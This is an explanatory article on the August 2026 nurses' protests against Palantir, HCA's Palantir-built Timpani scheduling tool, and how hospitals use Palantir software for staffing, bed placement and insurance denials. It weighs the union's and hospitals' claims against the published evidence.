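# Palantir's hospital operations and nurse staffing software, and the August 2026 nurses' protests against it

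## The August 2026 protests and how hospitals staff a unit

Palantir Technologies is an American software company whose products combine data from an organisation's separate systems so that staff can search it and run applications on it. Mountain View Voice (2025) names the billionaires Peter Thiel and Alex Karp as its founders, and lists Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Department of Homeland Security among its long-standing clients. In February 2026 the department signed a five-year agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion, according to *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026). Hospitals also buy tools built on Foundry, Palantir's general data platform, to forecast patient numbers, help assign beds, build nurse schedules and contest insurers' refusals to pay.

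National Nurses United (NNU) is the largest union of registered nurses in the US, with more than 225,000 members. It works through affiliates, so news reports about the same campaign may name the California Nurses Association, the Maine State Nurses Association or the National Nurses Organizing Committee. The last of these represents more than 10,000 nurses at 19 hospitals of the chain HCA Healthcare, according to NNU's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026). Those are about a tenth of HCA's hospitals. The union had been fighting HCA over staffing for years before Palantir became part of the dispute.

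HCA Healthcare (HCA), based in Nashville, is the largest for-profit hospital operator in the United States. It owns almost 190 hospitals, including Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, and the St. David's hospitals around Austin, Texas. The union puts HCA's 2025 profit at $6.8 billion. HCA and Palantir developed Timpani, a scheduling and staffing tool. According to 828newsNOW, an Asheville news site summarising HCA's description, the tool uses nurses' preferences, their skills and forecasts of patient volume.

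### August 27, 2026

On Thursday, August 27, National Nurses United (NNU) held protests in eight cities: Palo Alto, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Portland (Maine), Asheville, Austin and New Orleans. The main demand in every city was that hospitals and elected officials immediately cut all ties with Palantir. The union called the protests its largest coordinated action against the company so far. The demonstrations were small, and they drew attention because protesters stood in the road. The exact turnout is unclear. The union's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'* gives a total of "hundreds" of nurses across the eight cities, plus patients and allied groups. The only local report with a figure, from Austin, gives "dozens".

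The union says its members stopped traffic in all eight cities. Reporters described it in three, and the blockades they saw were short.

In Chicago, protesters gathered outside the Cook County Pension Fund building at 70 West Madison Street and blocked the street for about 15 minutes. They chose the fund because it invests nurses' pension money in Palantir. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago nurses plan downtown protest against Palantir*, the union puts the holding at $28 million and demands that the board sell all of it. A speaker from a Palestinian community group told the crowd that the Illinois state pension board had tripled its own Palantir investment since 2025, and called another demonstration for late September.

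In Asheville, the nurses met downtown and held up traffic on Broadway Street for several minutes, according to Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* (2026). Many local labour and activist groups joined them, as did one city council candidate. The protest here targeted an employer, HCA, which owns the hospital where the local NNU members work.

The Austin protesters marched down South Congress Avenue, blocking some of its lanes, to the offices of 8VC, a venture capital firm. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder and managing partner of 8VC, also co-founded Palantir in 2003. Protesters put "Palantir Out!" stickers on the front of the building, and Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, urged them to keep going. After the speeches, Jake Medwell, another 8VC co-founder, came outside to answer them. KWBU's *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against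 AI firm Palantir's role* (2026) reports that he told the protesters to do their research and said 8VC had nothing to do with Palantir, except that one of the partners "happened to start it years ago." This didn't really rebut the union, which had given Lonsdale's history as its reason for choosing the address. But he had a fair point about the site, since nobody at the protest suggested that 8VC has any part in how a hospital staffs its units.

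The organisers' event page, Medicare4All's *Join union nurses' Palantir Out Day of Action in Washington D.C*, listed a meeting point on Wisconsin Avenue and a rally half an hour later at the corner of M Street and Thomas Jefferson Street, in Georgetown. Palantir has had an office on Thomas Jefferson Street since at least 2019, when The Georgetowner described it. One speaker, April Ma from a local of the United Electrical workers' union, backed the nurses' demands and condemned a government that Ma said puts incarceration and mass surveillance ahead of marginalised patients. The union's own news service, UE (2026), reported the remarks. WAMU's *D.C. area nurses join nationwide protests over sharing of health data* (2026) led instead with the charge that Palantir's technology helps ICE find immigrants through Medicaid records.

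In Palo Alto, two busloads of nurses from Sacramento joined others from the Bay Area. Cathy Kennedy, one of NNU's presidents, told the journalist Sonali Kolhatkar that they had gone there because Palantir has its headquarters in the city. In January, Redwood City Pulse (2026) had already described the company's Palo Alto building as its former global headquarters, so Kennedy's information was out of date.

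The protests focused far more on immigration enforcement and war than on staffing. In each city, nurses set out 50 pairs of baby shoes in the street, one pair for every ten babies whom, by the union's count, federal agents had detained since the start of President Trump's second term. They carried red umbrellas with large eyes on them to show that nurses were watching Palantir. Protesters in Chicago and Austin chanted "No ICE, no war, no Palantir," and those in Asheville chanted the same words in a different order. The union's report on the day quotes six people, including the union's president, on detained children, deportations, Gaza, surveillance, and the 2025 federal budget law, which cut health spending. None of them mentions how many nurses work on a unit, though a Palestinian rights campaigner comes closest to the subject with a remark about patient care "in the hands of a machine".

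Further down, the same report does cover staffing, and there the union names one product, Timpani, and one chain, HCA. The only other hospital operator the union names is MaineHealth, which uses Palantir software for something else. At the protests, staffing came up most where HCA runs hospitals. Monica Gonzalez of NNU in Austin and Rebecca Speas, a cardiac nurse at Mission Hospital in Asheville, both said that Timpani leaves shifts short of nurses, although Mission's management says the hospital does not use it. Elizabeth, a nurse at the Chicago rally, also complained of untested technology deciding how many nurses a unit gets. But Elizabeth works at Cook County's public hospital, not for HCA, and the words Harrison quotes almost exactly match a sentence in the union's advance announcement, National Nurses United's *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*. The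 remark therefore shows the union's position but does not extend the complaint to a second hospital.

### The campaign before and after

The nurses joined an existing protest movement against Palantir. Climate campaigners had picketed its offices in several cities in July 2025, and in January 2026 about 100 activists protested outside its Palo Alto building against its contracts with ICE and the Israeli defence ministry. NNU members then held dozens of vigils across the country for Alex Pretti, a nurse killed by immigration agents while observing them in Minneapolis. The union called another vigil for February 5, by candlelight in a Palo Alto park near Palantir's offices, in memory of Pretti and others killed by immigration agents. National Nurses United's *Nurses, community allies to highlight connection between ICE violence and Palantir* already included a couple of sentences about faulty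 Timpani schedules, but was otherwise about immigration raids.

The Frist Art Museum in Nashville and its annual gala are named after the family behind HCA. Nurses had protested outside the gala for years over cuts to staff and services. At the April 18, 2026 gala, the union planned to hand guests flyers about HCA's dealings with Palantir. Its main charge was that HCA now uses Palantir's technology to make staffing decisions. Valerie Jean, a nurse at an HCA hospital in Florida, said the chain was trying to use AI "to justify further staffing cuts" and that the solution was to hire more nurses.

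The Maine protests were about MaineHealth's contract with Palantir. In March, nurses gathered at the office of Senator Susan Collins to ask her to return donations from Palantir, according to O'Brien's *Nurses Protest Palantir's Sweeping Attacks on Working People Across the Globe*. On May 1, nurses from Maine Medical Center in Portland held a press conference to demand that their employer, MaineHealth, drop the company. Janel Crowley, a board member of the state nurses' association, called the contract secret and told reporters that MaineHealth had refused to explain how it used patients' information, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). A second press conference followed on July 23, ten days after Johan Sebastian Durán Guerrero died in an encounter with immigration officers in nearby Biddeford.

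MaineHealth (2026) responded before the protest this time. It said on July 22 that it uses one Palantir product, and only to find patterns in insurers' denials and compare them with the insurers' own policies, so that it can challenge incorrect denials faster. It said the tool plays no part in clinical decisions and had helped overturn denials for thousands of patients. The union doesn't dispute the purpose. National Nurses United's *MaineHealth management refuses to cut ties with Palantir* describes the contract as a way to automate communications with insurance companies, and objects that its terms remain unknown. So by both sides' accounts, the Maine dispute is about secrecy, patient data and Palantir's other customers, not staffing.

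The largest turnout came a month after the August protests, on September 30, when nurses attending their union's annual convention in San Francisco marched from the Marriott Marquis hotel to the ICE building on Sansome Street. Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand 'Palantir out!'* (2026) described hundreds of marchers, while Michelle Gutierrez Vo, president of the California affiliate, estimated 1,500, nearly everyone at the convention. Some marchers complained about the software's effect on bed placement and staffing. Many told Gazetteer SF that they did not know whether their own hospital used Palantir but feared that it soon would.

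### Who decides what on a hospital unit

The union and the hospitals are not always talking about the same decisions when they argue about Timpani. In Austin, Gonzalez said HCA uses it for "patient assignments" and "staffing." Nancy Lindell, the spokesperson for Mission Health in Asheville, said it does not independently make "scheduling decisions." Both statements could be true, because patient assignments, staffing and scheduling are separate decisions in a hospital, and different people make them.

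The first step in staffing is scheduling, which means deciding weeks ahead which nurse works which shift. Hospitals usually schedule by unit, a ward with its own beds and nurses, such as cardiac care or maternity. The unit manager, a nurse who runs the ward and is responsible for its budget, normally draws up or approves the schedule after the nurses have requested days off. Each schedule often covers four to six weeks. Because nobody knows that far ahead how many patients the unit will have, the manager plans for a typical number.

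Staffing means deciding how many nurses the unit has on a given shift. The hospital decides this in the last day or few hours before the shift, once it knows which patients it has and which nurses have called in sick. In many hospitals a central staffing office makes the decision, and a nursing supervisor takes over at night. The office considers all the units together and moves staff between them. It can send a float nurse, who belongs to no single unit, offer overtime, or bring in someone from an agency. If a unit has fewer patients than planned, the office can tell a nurse to stay home. Unit managers press for what they think they need, and their influence varies by hospital. The union is referring to this decision when it says that an office in Nashville has displaced HCA's local managers.

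The charge nurse, an experienced nurse who leads the unit for that shift, then decides which nurse cares for which patients. This is called assignment. A sensible charge nurse spreads the hardest cases among the nurses, avoids giving a new graduate a patient on an unfamiliar machine, and tries to give nurses the same patients they had the day before.

Bed placement, the choice of unit and bed for each arriving or transferred patient, also goes on day and night. A bed coordinator usually handles it for the whole hospital, consulting the charge nurse on the receiving unit and considering the patient's condition, the equipment in the room and whether an infection requires isolation. Placement affects nurses' work directly because every patient who comes up from the emergency department is added to a nurse's assignment, often in the middle of a shift.

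The census is the number of patients in a unit or hospital at a given time. Acuity is how much nursing care a patient needs. A patient waiting for a ride home and a patient in the first hours after heart surgery each add one to the census, but the second may need a nurse almost constantly. The staffing target is the number of nurses a hospital sets for a given census. Hospitals often express it as nursing hours per patient day.

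The arithmetic behind that last unit is simple. To keep one nurse on the ward around the clock takes 24 hours of nursing a day. If staffing is the same day and night, and one counts only nurses who take patients, then

nurses on a shift = census × target hours per patient day ÷ 24.

A unit with 24 patients and a target of six nursing hours per patient per day needs 24 × 6 ÷ 24 = 6 nurses on each shift, or one for every four patients. If the target is cut to five hours, the unit needs five nurses, who average 4.8 patients each. The unit can then fill every shift and meet its target exactly while its nurses have more patients than before. A target based only on the number of patients also ignores how sick they are, so the same six nurses could have a quiet day or an unmanageable one. Some hospitals adjust for this by scoring patients and adding hours for the sickest.

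A nurse who comes on shift expecting four patients and gets six can't tell why from the number alone. Management may have lowered the staffing target. The forecast behind the schedule may have been too low, or two colleagues may have called in sick and the staffing office found nobody to replace them. The charge nurse may have given a colleague fewer patients because one of them was very ill, or the bed coordinator may have sent up several admissions at once. Software can contribute to any of these, but a scheduling tool that only fills the shifts a manager requests isn't responsible for how many the manager requests.

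## Which hospitals use Palantir's software, and for what

Palantir's software can affect how many nurses a unit has only where the hospital uses it for staffing, and several customers bought it for other purposes. A slide in Palantir's *AI for Hospitals* (2025) divides the company's hospital products into six groups. The three relevant here are capacity management, which covers beds and patient flow; staffing and scheduling; and revenue cycle management, which means billing insurers and collecting what they owe. The other three are clinical care, clinical research, and IT and analytics.

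*Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, gives a useful starting list of customers. Both groups are activist organisations that want hospitals to drop Palantir. Some entries match what the hospitals have published, and others have much weaker support. The list also includes two organisations that don't run hospitals. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and Option Care Health gives patients intravenous drugs outside hospital, often at home. Option Care signed up in 2024, partly for nurse scheduling.

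### The known customers

HCA uses Timpani, the tool it built with Palantir, to schedule and staff nurses. The two companies began working together in January 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*, and presented an early version at a Palantir customer event that June. By April 2025 about 7,000 staff used it daily, according to *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), an article in HCA's own magazine. The nurses' campaign has not ended the arrangement. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), published on December 1, announced a protest in Tampa the next day to demand that HCA end its Palantir contracts.

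Cleveland Clinic and Tampa General Hospital came first, in the summer of 2021. According to a June 2023 CNBC story republished by Newsio, a team of four Palantir employees, led by Drew Goldstein and Jeremy David, spent weeks shadowing doctors and nurses at both hospitals. In Cleveland they began with patient flow, especially discharges. The clinic officially launched the software in March 2023, two months after announcing a ten-year agreement. Both parties confirmed the agreement to Healthcare Dive but did not disclose the price. Cleveland Clinic now describes its Virtual Command Center as a set of modules that manage and forecast beds, patient demand, staffing and operating-room schedules, so the clinic uses Palantir's software for both beds and nurse staffing.

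Tampa General first used Palantir's software to help nurse managers find people free to work a shift. By June 2024, it had added bed placement to its uses, which also included patient itineraries and staffing allocation (Tampa General Hospital, 2024). According to a later announcement from the hospital, it uses the software in more than a dozen ways, including for billing.

Nebraska Medicine, an academic health system in Omaha, announced a multi-year contract in September 2024. According to the factsheet, it uses the software to discharge patients faster and to answer denied claims, neither of which involves nurse staffing.

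The best evidence that Mount Sinai, in New York, uses Palantir's software for bed management is a remark by one of its executives at a Palantir event. DailyPalantir, a newsletter that follows the company, quotes the executive as saying that the hospital had cut patients' stays by 1.5 days, freeing an average of 20 beds a month. The quotation doesn't mention nurse staffing.

Lifepoint Health runs more than 60 acute care hospitals, and many of their patients live in rural areas. According to the factsheet, Lifepoint uses Foundry to connect data between hospitals and to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The factsheet's source for this is an article from another health software company rather than a statement by Lifepoint.

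The evidence on Cone Health, in North Carolina, is even weaker, and the claim that it works with Palantir is for now only an allegation. Medicare4All's *Take action*, a petition in the nurses' campaign, names Cone and HCA as companies that have begun working with Palantir to automate "unsafe staffing". The petition doesn't specify a product, contract or date, and the campaigners' factsheet omits Cone. If the allegation is true, it matters because the staffing complaint would extend beyond HCA.

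Two customers bought the software only to help them collect payment. One was New York City's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, which had a multi-million-dollar contract for software that scanned patients' health notes to improve billing to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. American Friends Service Committee researchers made the contract public through a records request. The news site The Intercept reported on it in February 2026, community groups took it to the City Council, and in March the hospitals announced that they were dropping it. The factsheet attributes this decision to the organisers' pressure. That is the organisers' own account, but the timing makes it plausible.

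The other is MaineHealth, which said in a July 2026 statement that the tool's only function is contesting denials. It added that it is continuously evaluating AI products, which leaves open other uses later. The union complains that nobody outside can check what MaineHealth says. According to National Nurses United, the contract goes back at least to 2025, and executives have refused several requests for its details, most recently in a letter on July 13. The factsheet cites a September 2025 Palantir video about its work in Maine, so the arrangement was public by then, though its terms were not. The nurses can't easily use public-records laws as the New York campaigners did, because those laws generally cover public bodies and MaineHealth is a private non-profit.

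The table sets out these uses. A dash means that none of the sources connects the hospital with that use.

| Hospital system | Beds and patient flow | Nurse staffing or scheduling | Billing or denials | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCA Healthcare | – | Yes (Timpani) | – | January 2023 | Becker's Hospital Review; HCA Healthcare |
| Cleveland Clinic | Yes | Yes | – | 2021; full launch March 2023 | Cleveland Clinic; Newsio |
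| Tampa General | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2021 | Tampa General Hospital; Tampa General Hospital |
| Nebraska Medicine | Yes | – | Yes | September 2024 | Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee |
| Mount Sinai | Yes | – | – | By January 2024 | DailyPalantir |
| Lifepoint Health | – (shared data, sepsis detection) | – | – | Not given | Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee |
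| Cone Health | – | Alleged by the union's campaign | – | Not given | Medicare4All |
| MaineHealth | No | No | Yes, its only use | By 2025 | MaineHealth; National Nurses United |
| NYC Health + Hospitals | – | – | Yes | Not given; decision to drop it March 2026 | Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee |

This list is far from complete. Palantir confirmed in February 2025 that it had added more than 20 healthcare customers since Cleveland Clinic and Tampa General, according to MedCity News' *How Tampa General Hospital's Partnership with Palantir Is Shortening Its Innovation Timelines* (2025). Some of these may not be hospitals. One of them, New York's Hospital for Special Surgery, uses a Palantir tool that gathers each patient's history into a single summary. Nurses in San Francisco understandably did not know whether their own hospital was a customer.

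### How far Timpani has spread

Timpani started at nine sites in 2023. That summer, HCA planned to add five hospitals in August and reach 40 by March 2024. HCA Healthcare's *Technology* (2024), published in May of that year, describes a larger plan to add another 80 hospitals in the first half of 2024, which would have brought the total to 89.

HCA seems to have missed that target by more than a year. *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions*, from HCA's purchasing affiliate HealthTrust, reports that Timpani was in 50 hospitals during 2024, with more to be added that year. In April 2025, HCA expected the tool to reach over 100 sites by December. According to Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role* (2025), HCA's finance chief, Michael Marks, told an investors' conference late that year that nearly 100 hospitals had it. Marks also said the company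 had learned how hard it is to "change behavior on the ground", and that it now had to be as good at introducing such tools as at building them.

A later figure appears to be lower. Marks said nearly 100 hospitals, but Justice's article for the American Medical Association, *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, puts Timpani at "nearly 80". The article is undated, but it probably dates from 2026, after Marks's statement, because it gives HCA almost 190 hospitals and more than 2,600 care sites. HCA had 189 hospitals and about 2,600 outpatient sites at the end of March 2026 (HCA Healthcare, 2026). In late 2025 it still had 191 hospitals.

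The newest count, however, is that HCA had introduced Timpani at roughly 130 of its 190 locations. The magazine Wired reported this figure by early October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026).

It is more likely that the medical association's article repeated an old number than that HCA withdrew the tool from some hospitals and then expanded again, since none of these sources mentions a withdrawal. Some of the difference may also arise because the figure in HCA's magazine is for "sites", Marks's is for hospitals, and Wired's is for "locations". HCA was testing a version for emergency departments in 2025, and the patient forecasts in *Empowering Care Teams With the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Schlosser, 2025) cover three freestanding emergency rooms as well as hospitals. Including such places would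 raise the total.

The factsheet's figure of over 80 hospitals doesn't support the lower number. Its references are a 2023 Becker's article and a May 2024 HCA article, and neither reports 80 hospitals using Timpani. The HCA article gives only a plan to add 80, so the campaigners appear to have treated the planned number as the current one.

The figures indicate that the rollout kept growing but ran well behind HCA's plans. In October 2026, about 60 HCA locations still lacked Timpani by the highest count of the rollout, and more than 100 hospitals lacked it by the lowest. A short-staffed shift at an HCA hospital can therefore count as evidence against the software only if the hospital is known to use it. HCA's magazine names four hospitals in connection with the rollout: UCF Lake Nona in Orlando, TriStar Hendersonville in Tennessee, HCA Houston Healthcare Northwest, and Medical City Green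 Oaks in Texas. It is unclear how many of the 19 HCA hospitals where the union represents nurses are among the other hospitals using Timpani.

The uneven pace of adoption also matters when judging complaints from hospitals that use Timpani. Problems in a unit's second month with new scheduling software may only reflect a bad start. That is a weak explanation for the complaints of Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader who criticised Timpani to Wired, because her Florida hospital had adopted it nearly two years before.

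### Is Timpani the same thing as HCA Inspire?

Mission Hospital in Asheville has HCA Inspire. Its spokesperson, Nancy Lindell, told the Asheville Citizen Times, in a report carried by Cardinal & Pine, that Inspire is a separate application from Timpani and that Mission does not currently use Timpani. The union has twice written that Timpani is "otherwise known as HCA Inspire", in its April announcement of the Nashville gala protest and again in August. If the union were right, every hospital with Inspire, including Mission, would have Timpani.

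The names Timpani and Inspire probably became mixed up because nurses open Timpani's mobile version through Inspire. According to HCA's own magazine, the mobile version "lives on the HCA Inspire App". Kalli Lynch, who coordinates neonatal intensive care nurses at TriStar Hendersonville, uses it to see who is working each day, enter preferences and time-off requests, and pick up extra shifts. Lynch calls it "the Inspire app" when praising it.

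Timpani builds the schedule, and nurses can see it through Inspire, an app on their phones. The two are not quite one product, and a hospital could have Inspire without Timpani, as Lindell said was the case at Mission.

But "separate" probably goes too far as well. Rebecca Speas, a cardiac nurse who spoke at the Asheville protest, said that Mission's nurses see the name Timpani when Inspire updates or shows an error message. This suggests that Mission's copy of the app contains some Timpani code or tries to connect to a Timpani service, but it doesn't show that Timpani draws up Mission's schedules. HCA may well send the same app to all its hospitals and switch on the Timpani parts only where it has introduced the full system, which would produce the messages Speas described.

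Speas said that nurses at Mission "have been told that Timpani is not our hospital yet", and that they want to keep it out. The hospital and Speas, its best-known critic there, therefore more or less agree that Mission has not adopted Timpani. The union's national press releases differ from both accounts. Without further evidence, complaints about staffing at Mission can't count as complaints about Timpani.

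HCA Healthcare has described Timpani as "a family of products" that includes the scheduling and staffing tool. A hospital might use one of these products and not another, so the denial "we do not use Timpani" is less exact than it sounds. Whoever prepares a unit's monthly schedule at Mission could settle the matter by saying which program produces the first draft.

### The claim that Palantir manages 21% of hospital beds

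In April 2026 National Nurses United cited an unnamed Palantir executive's claim that the company's software was managing 21% of US hospital beds by August 2024. In August 2026 the union stated as fact, without citing the executive, that Palantir manages more than one-fifth of the country's beds.

The factsheet credits only "company executives". It cites an April 2025 Forbes story about Palantir suing a startup, but the link is for a different Forbes article, about trust and transparency. The executive's name and words are therefore still unknown.

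Palantir's named executives have made similar claims, in more careful wording than the union's. In the CNBC story from June 2023, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, said "we're at 13% of beds in the U.S." A company spokesperson told MedCity News in February 2025 that Palantir worked with more than 30% of US healthcare providers "by beds". The 21% that the union attributes to an executive in August 2024 is consistent with the growth Palantir claimed, so there is no reason to think the union invented the number.

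But these figures measure how big Palantir's customers are, as the biographies of the two men who run its US healthcare business show. Milken Institute's *Jeremy David* describes David's portfolio as more than 16% of the US healthcare system by admissions. ViVE's *Drew Goldstein*, a conference biography, puts the share at more than 17%. Such figures count all admissions at every health system with a contract, whether the software runs in all of its hospitals or only one, and regardless of what it does there.

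The figures are also hard to reconcile. A group of hospitals with 30% of the beds should have much more than 16% or 17% of the admissions, unless its beds are unusually empty or its patients stay unusually long. The biographies are undated, so they may be older than the spokesperson's figure. Palantir may also have counted different sets of customers.

A customer can have far more beds than the software affects, as HCA shows. When Sankar gave the 13% figure, HCA had 186 hospitals, and Timpani had started at nine sites. Cleveland Clinic and Tampa General, the two customers in the CNBC story, together have about two dozen hospitals and far fewer than 13% of the country's beds. Sankar's total therefore either included HCA hospitals that had not yet received the tool or depended on large customers that the story did not name.

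The gap had narrowed by 2026 but not closed. Timpani had reached 68% of HCA's locations if it was at 130 of 190, or 42% of its hospitals if it was at 80 of 189. A count of customers' beds would include all of HCA's, including those at Mission Hospital, which says it does not use Timpani.

"Manages" is also inaccurate for many of the hospitals that do have the software. Timpani schedules nurses and doesn't assign patients to beds. Staff at Cleveland Clinic and Tampa General do use Palantir's tools to help place patients, so the union's word is more accurate there. MaineHealth's beds would also count towards the total, although its Palantir software does nothing for patients there except help in disputes with their insurers.

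## How the software forecasts patient numbers and assigns beds

To place a patient, a bed coordinator needs to know which beds are empty and clean, who is about to go home, who is on the way and what they need. Hospitals usually keep this information in several systems. The electronic health record holds admissions, transfers, discharge orders and infection warnings. The operating-room schedule shows who will need a bed after surgery, and another program may track which rooms the cleaners have finished. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026), a review of hospital command centres, also lists patients stuck in the emergency department and the number of beds with a nurse to cover them.

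Palantir's tools bring these feeds together in Foundry, match them to the right patients and rooms, and show the result on one screen. The hospital keeps its existing record system. Etter Hoang, Tampa General's chief data and analytics officer, said in TechSpot's *Palantir system helps Florida hospital save 886 lives* that the hospital puts "Palantir's toolsets on top of the data" from patient records and machines.

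The next step is to forecast the census. The sum itself is easy:

census later = census now + admissions and transfers in − discharges and transfers out.

The hard part of forecasting patient numbers is estimating arrivals and departures. A hospital knows its planned operations in advance, and emergency arrivals follow fairly regular patterns by hour and weekday, but a discharge can depend on a late test result or on whether a relative can drive the patient home. Palantir (2023) announced that its software forecasts admissions, discharges and transfers, but did not explain the method. *Practical development and operationalization of a 12-hour hospital...* describes another hospital's model, which gives an idea of the data such a forecast needs. Its developers used 19 months of hourly patient counts, admissions and discharges, and tried adding doctors' expected discharge dates and discharge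 orders. They left out data from after mid-February 2020 because they thought the pandemic would require significant changes to the model. Forecasts based on past patterns are least reliable when those patterns change, which is also when a hospital is likely to be short of beds.

The software then suggests a bed. Tampa General Hospital divides this step into "eligibility" and "prioritization". Eligibility covers which beds could take the patient, given the illness, equipment and any need for isolation. Prioritization determines who goes first when several patients could use the same bed.

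Finally, a staff member accepts or changes the software's suggestion. Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee write at one point in their factsheet that AI is "deciding" where patients go, but they describe the Cleveland and Tampa tools as ones that "recommend". Palantir also calls the output recommendations, and Tampa General calls its tools decision support. So even in the critics' more detailed account, staff make the final choice. In practice, a coordinator with 20 people waiting may accept nearly everything the software suggests, and the hospitals' announcements don't include figures on how often staff overrule it.

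### Hospital 360 at Cleveland Clinic

Hospital 360 is the part of Cleveland Clinic's Virtual Command Center that helps staff manage beds. It shows the current number of patients and forecasts how much room the hospitals will have. It also records how many patients transfer in and how long each transfer waits for a bed assignment. Cleveland Clinic's *How AI Assists With Staffing, Scheduling and Once-Tedious Tasks*, apparently from February 2024, reports that Hospital 360 was running at the main campus and at Hillcrest, South Pointe and Euclid hospitals. Those are four of the clinic's more than 20 hospitals.

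Nurse managers use Hospital 360 together with Staffing Matrix, a module that shows how many nurses each unit has. The staffing numbers matter because a hospital can't safely fill an empty bed without a nurse free to look after the patient. A third module, for operating rooms, can estimate how much space the recovery unit will have after surgery.

The forecasts probably came later than the display. Palantir's January 2023 announcement of the partnership described the forecasting in the present tense, but HLTH (2023), a health technology events company, wrote that the command centre would make forecasts "once completed". HLTH did list one predictive function as already existing, which was finding expected bottlenecks so that staff could prioritise discharges.

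Managers say the main benefit is saving time. They used to gather the information from several sources by hand, and Shannon Pengel, the main campus's chief nursing officer, says the software is quicker and more accurate. The clinic's article gives no figures for how close the forecasts come to the actual number of patients, or how often staff reject a suggested bed.

### Tampa General's placement tools

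Tampa General's system is more complicated because the hospital was already working with another supplier, GE HealthCare. The hospital's command centre, formerly called CareComm, runs around the clock. Tampa General's web page *TGH Care Coordination Center* describes the centre as powered by a partnership with GE and "enhanced" by Palantir's platform. The centre's staff have more than 20 applications, including a live view of free beds and a list of obstacles to each discharge. In May 2025, Bruce reported in *How Tampa General Hospital uses the same tech as the military* that the hospital would move the command centre to Palantir over the following months. The hospital's undated page doesn't show how far that move has gone.

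Tampa General Hospital's post-anaesthesia care unit, where patients recover right after surgery, was one of the first places where Palantir's software helped with beds. If patients who are ready to leave the unit have no bed to go to, it fills up and operations have to wait. Scott Arnold, the hospital's chief digital and innovation officer, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Tampa General is boosting efficiency through analytics* that predictions had improved bed placement there and shortened transfers. In June 2024 the hospital announced Hospital Sync, a wider set of tools that would combine the hospital's clinical rules with live data and large language models to suggest who should go where.

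The best-documented tool at Tampa General predicts discharges. In the summer of 2026, two MIT students, Ryan Gibson and David Izrailov, built a model for a 40-bed heart unit. The hospital could already predict how many patients would leave each day, but not which ones. According to MIT Sloan's *Ready2Go*, the model runs at 9:59 every morning, just before staff meet to discuss their patients. It uses vital signs, test results, medicines, orders, insurance details and case managers' notes to estimate each patient's chance of leaving within 48 hours. Case managers, who arrange departures, then see patients ranked by that chance in Care Progression Navigator, an application they already use.

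The students trained and tested the model on 8,850 hospital stays. When comparing a patient who left within 48 hours with one who didn't, the model gave the first patient a higher probability of leaving 84% of the time. Its yes-or-no predictions were correct 76% of the time, which would mean about ten wrong predictions a day on a full unit. When it predicted that a patient would stay, it was right 91% of the time, so most of its mistakes must have been patients who stayed after it predicted they would leave. Such mistakes matter a lot if the hospital has promised the bed to someone in the emergency department, but hardly matter if it only uses the predictions to prioritize a case manager's work.

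### The published results

Hospitals have published several encouraging figures, usually in announcements about their work with Palantir. Becker's Hospital Review's *Palantir poised for big healthcare expansion* reported Cleveland Clinic's figures, and Medical Design Development's *Nebraska Medicine, Palantir using AI technology to advance healthcare* gives those of Nebraska Medicine, the Omaha health system. A "hold" in the table is a patient who has to stay in the recovery unit because no bed is available elsewhere. A discharge lounge is a room where patients can wait for their ride home, freeing their beds for others.

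| Hospital | Result | Period | Compared with | Control group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Clinic | Transfers from other hospitals up 8% | About three months from March 2023 | Not given | None reported | Becker's Hospital Review |
| Tampa General | Time to place patients down 83% | Not given | Not given | None reported | Tampa General Hospital |
| Tampa General | Recovery-unit holds down 28% | Not given | Not given | None reported | Tampa General Hospital |
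| Tampa General | Average stay of sepsis patients down 30% | Not given | Not given | None reported | Tampa General Hospital |
| Nebraska Medicine | Discharge lounge use up by more than 2,000% | Since it began using Palantir | Before Palantir | None reported | Medical Design Development |
| Nebraska Medicine | One hour less, on average, from discharge order to departure | Since it began using Palantir | Before Palantir | None reported | Medical Design Development |

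None of these results comes with a control group of similar units or hospitals that did not get the software. This matters because hospitals can also improve without it. Cleveland Clinic's *Bed assigning program improves ED to inpatient process* reports that, before South Pointe received Hospital 360, the hospital cut the time between deciding to admit an emergency patient and the patient's departure for the ward by 20%. It did this by assigning beds faster and shortening the handover between nurses. The time from arriving at the hospital to reaching the ward was shortest in the autumn, then rose in December and January as the hospital filled up. If Palantir's software had been introduced at the start of that autumn, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made it look very effective.

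Tampa General's 83% cut in placement time is the most impressive figure but also the hardest to interpret, because the hospital doesn't define placement time. It could mean the patient's whole wait or only the time a coordinator spends choosing a bed. Recovery-unit holds fell much less, which suggests the narrower meaning, since choosing beds faster doesn't empty any. The June 2024 announcement already included the 83% figure, and Tampa General Hospital (2025) repeated it in December 2025, this time crediting Care Progression Navigator. It therefore looks like a single early measurement that the hospital hasn't updated.

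The 30% shorter stays for sepsis patients are weak evidence about bed placement, because the hospital credits them to a separate Palantir tool, Sepsis Hub. That tool warns staff about patients who may have sepsis so that treatment can start sooner.

On its command centre page, Tampa General also claims $40 million in savings, 20,000 fewer excess days in hospital and the equivalent of 30 extra beds. These results can't be credited to Palantir, because Varghese attributes the savings to the GE system and cites articles from 2020, a year before the hospital began using Palantir's software.

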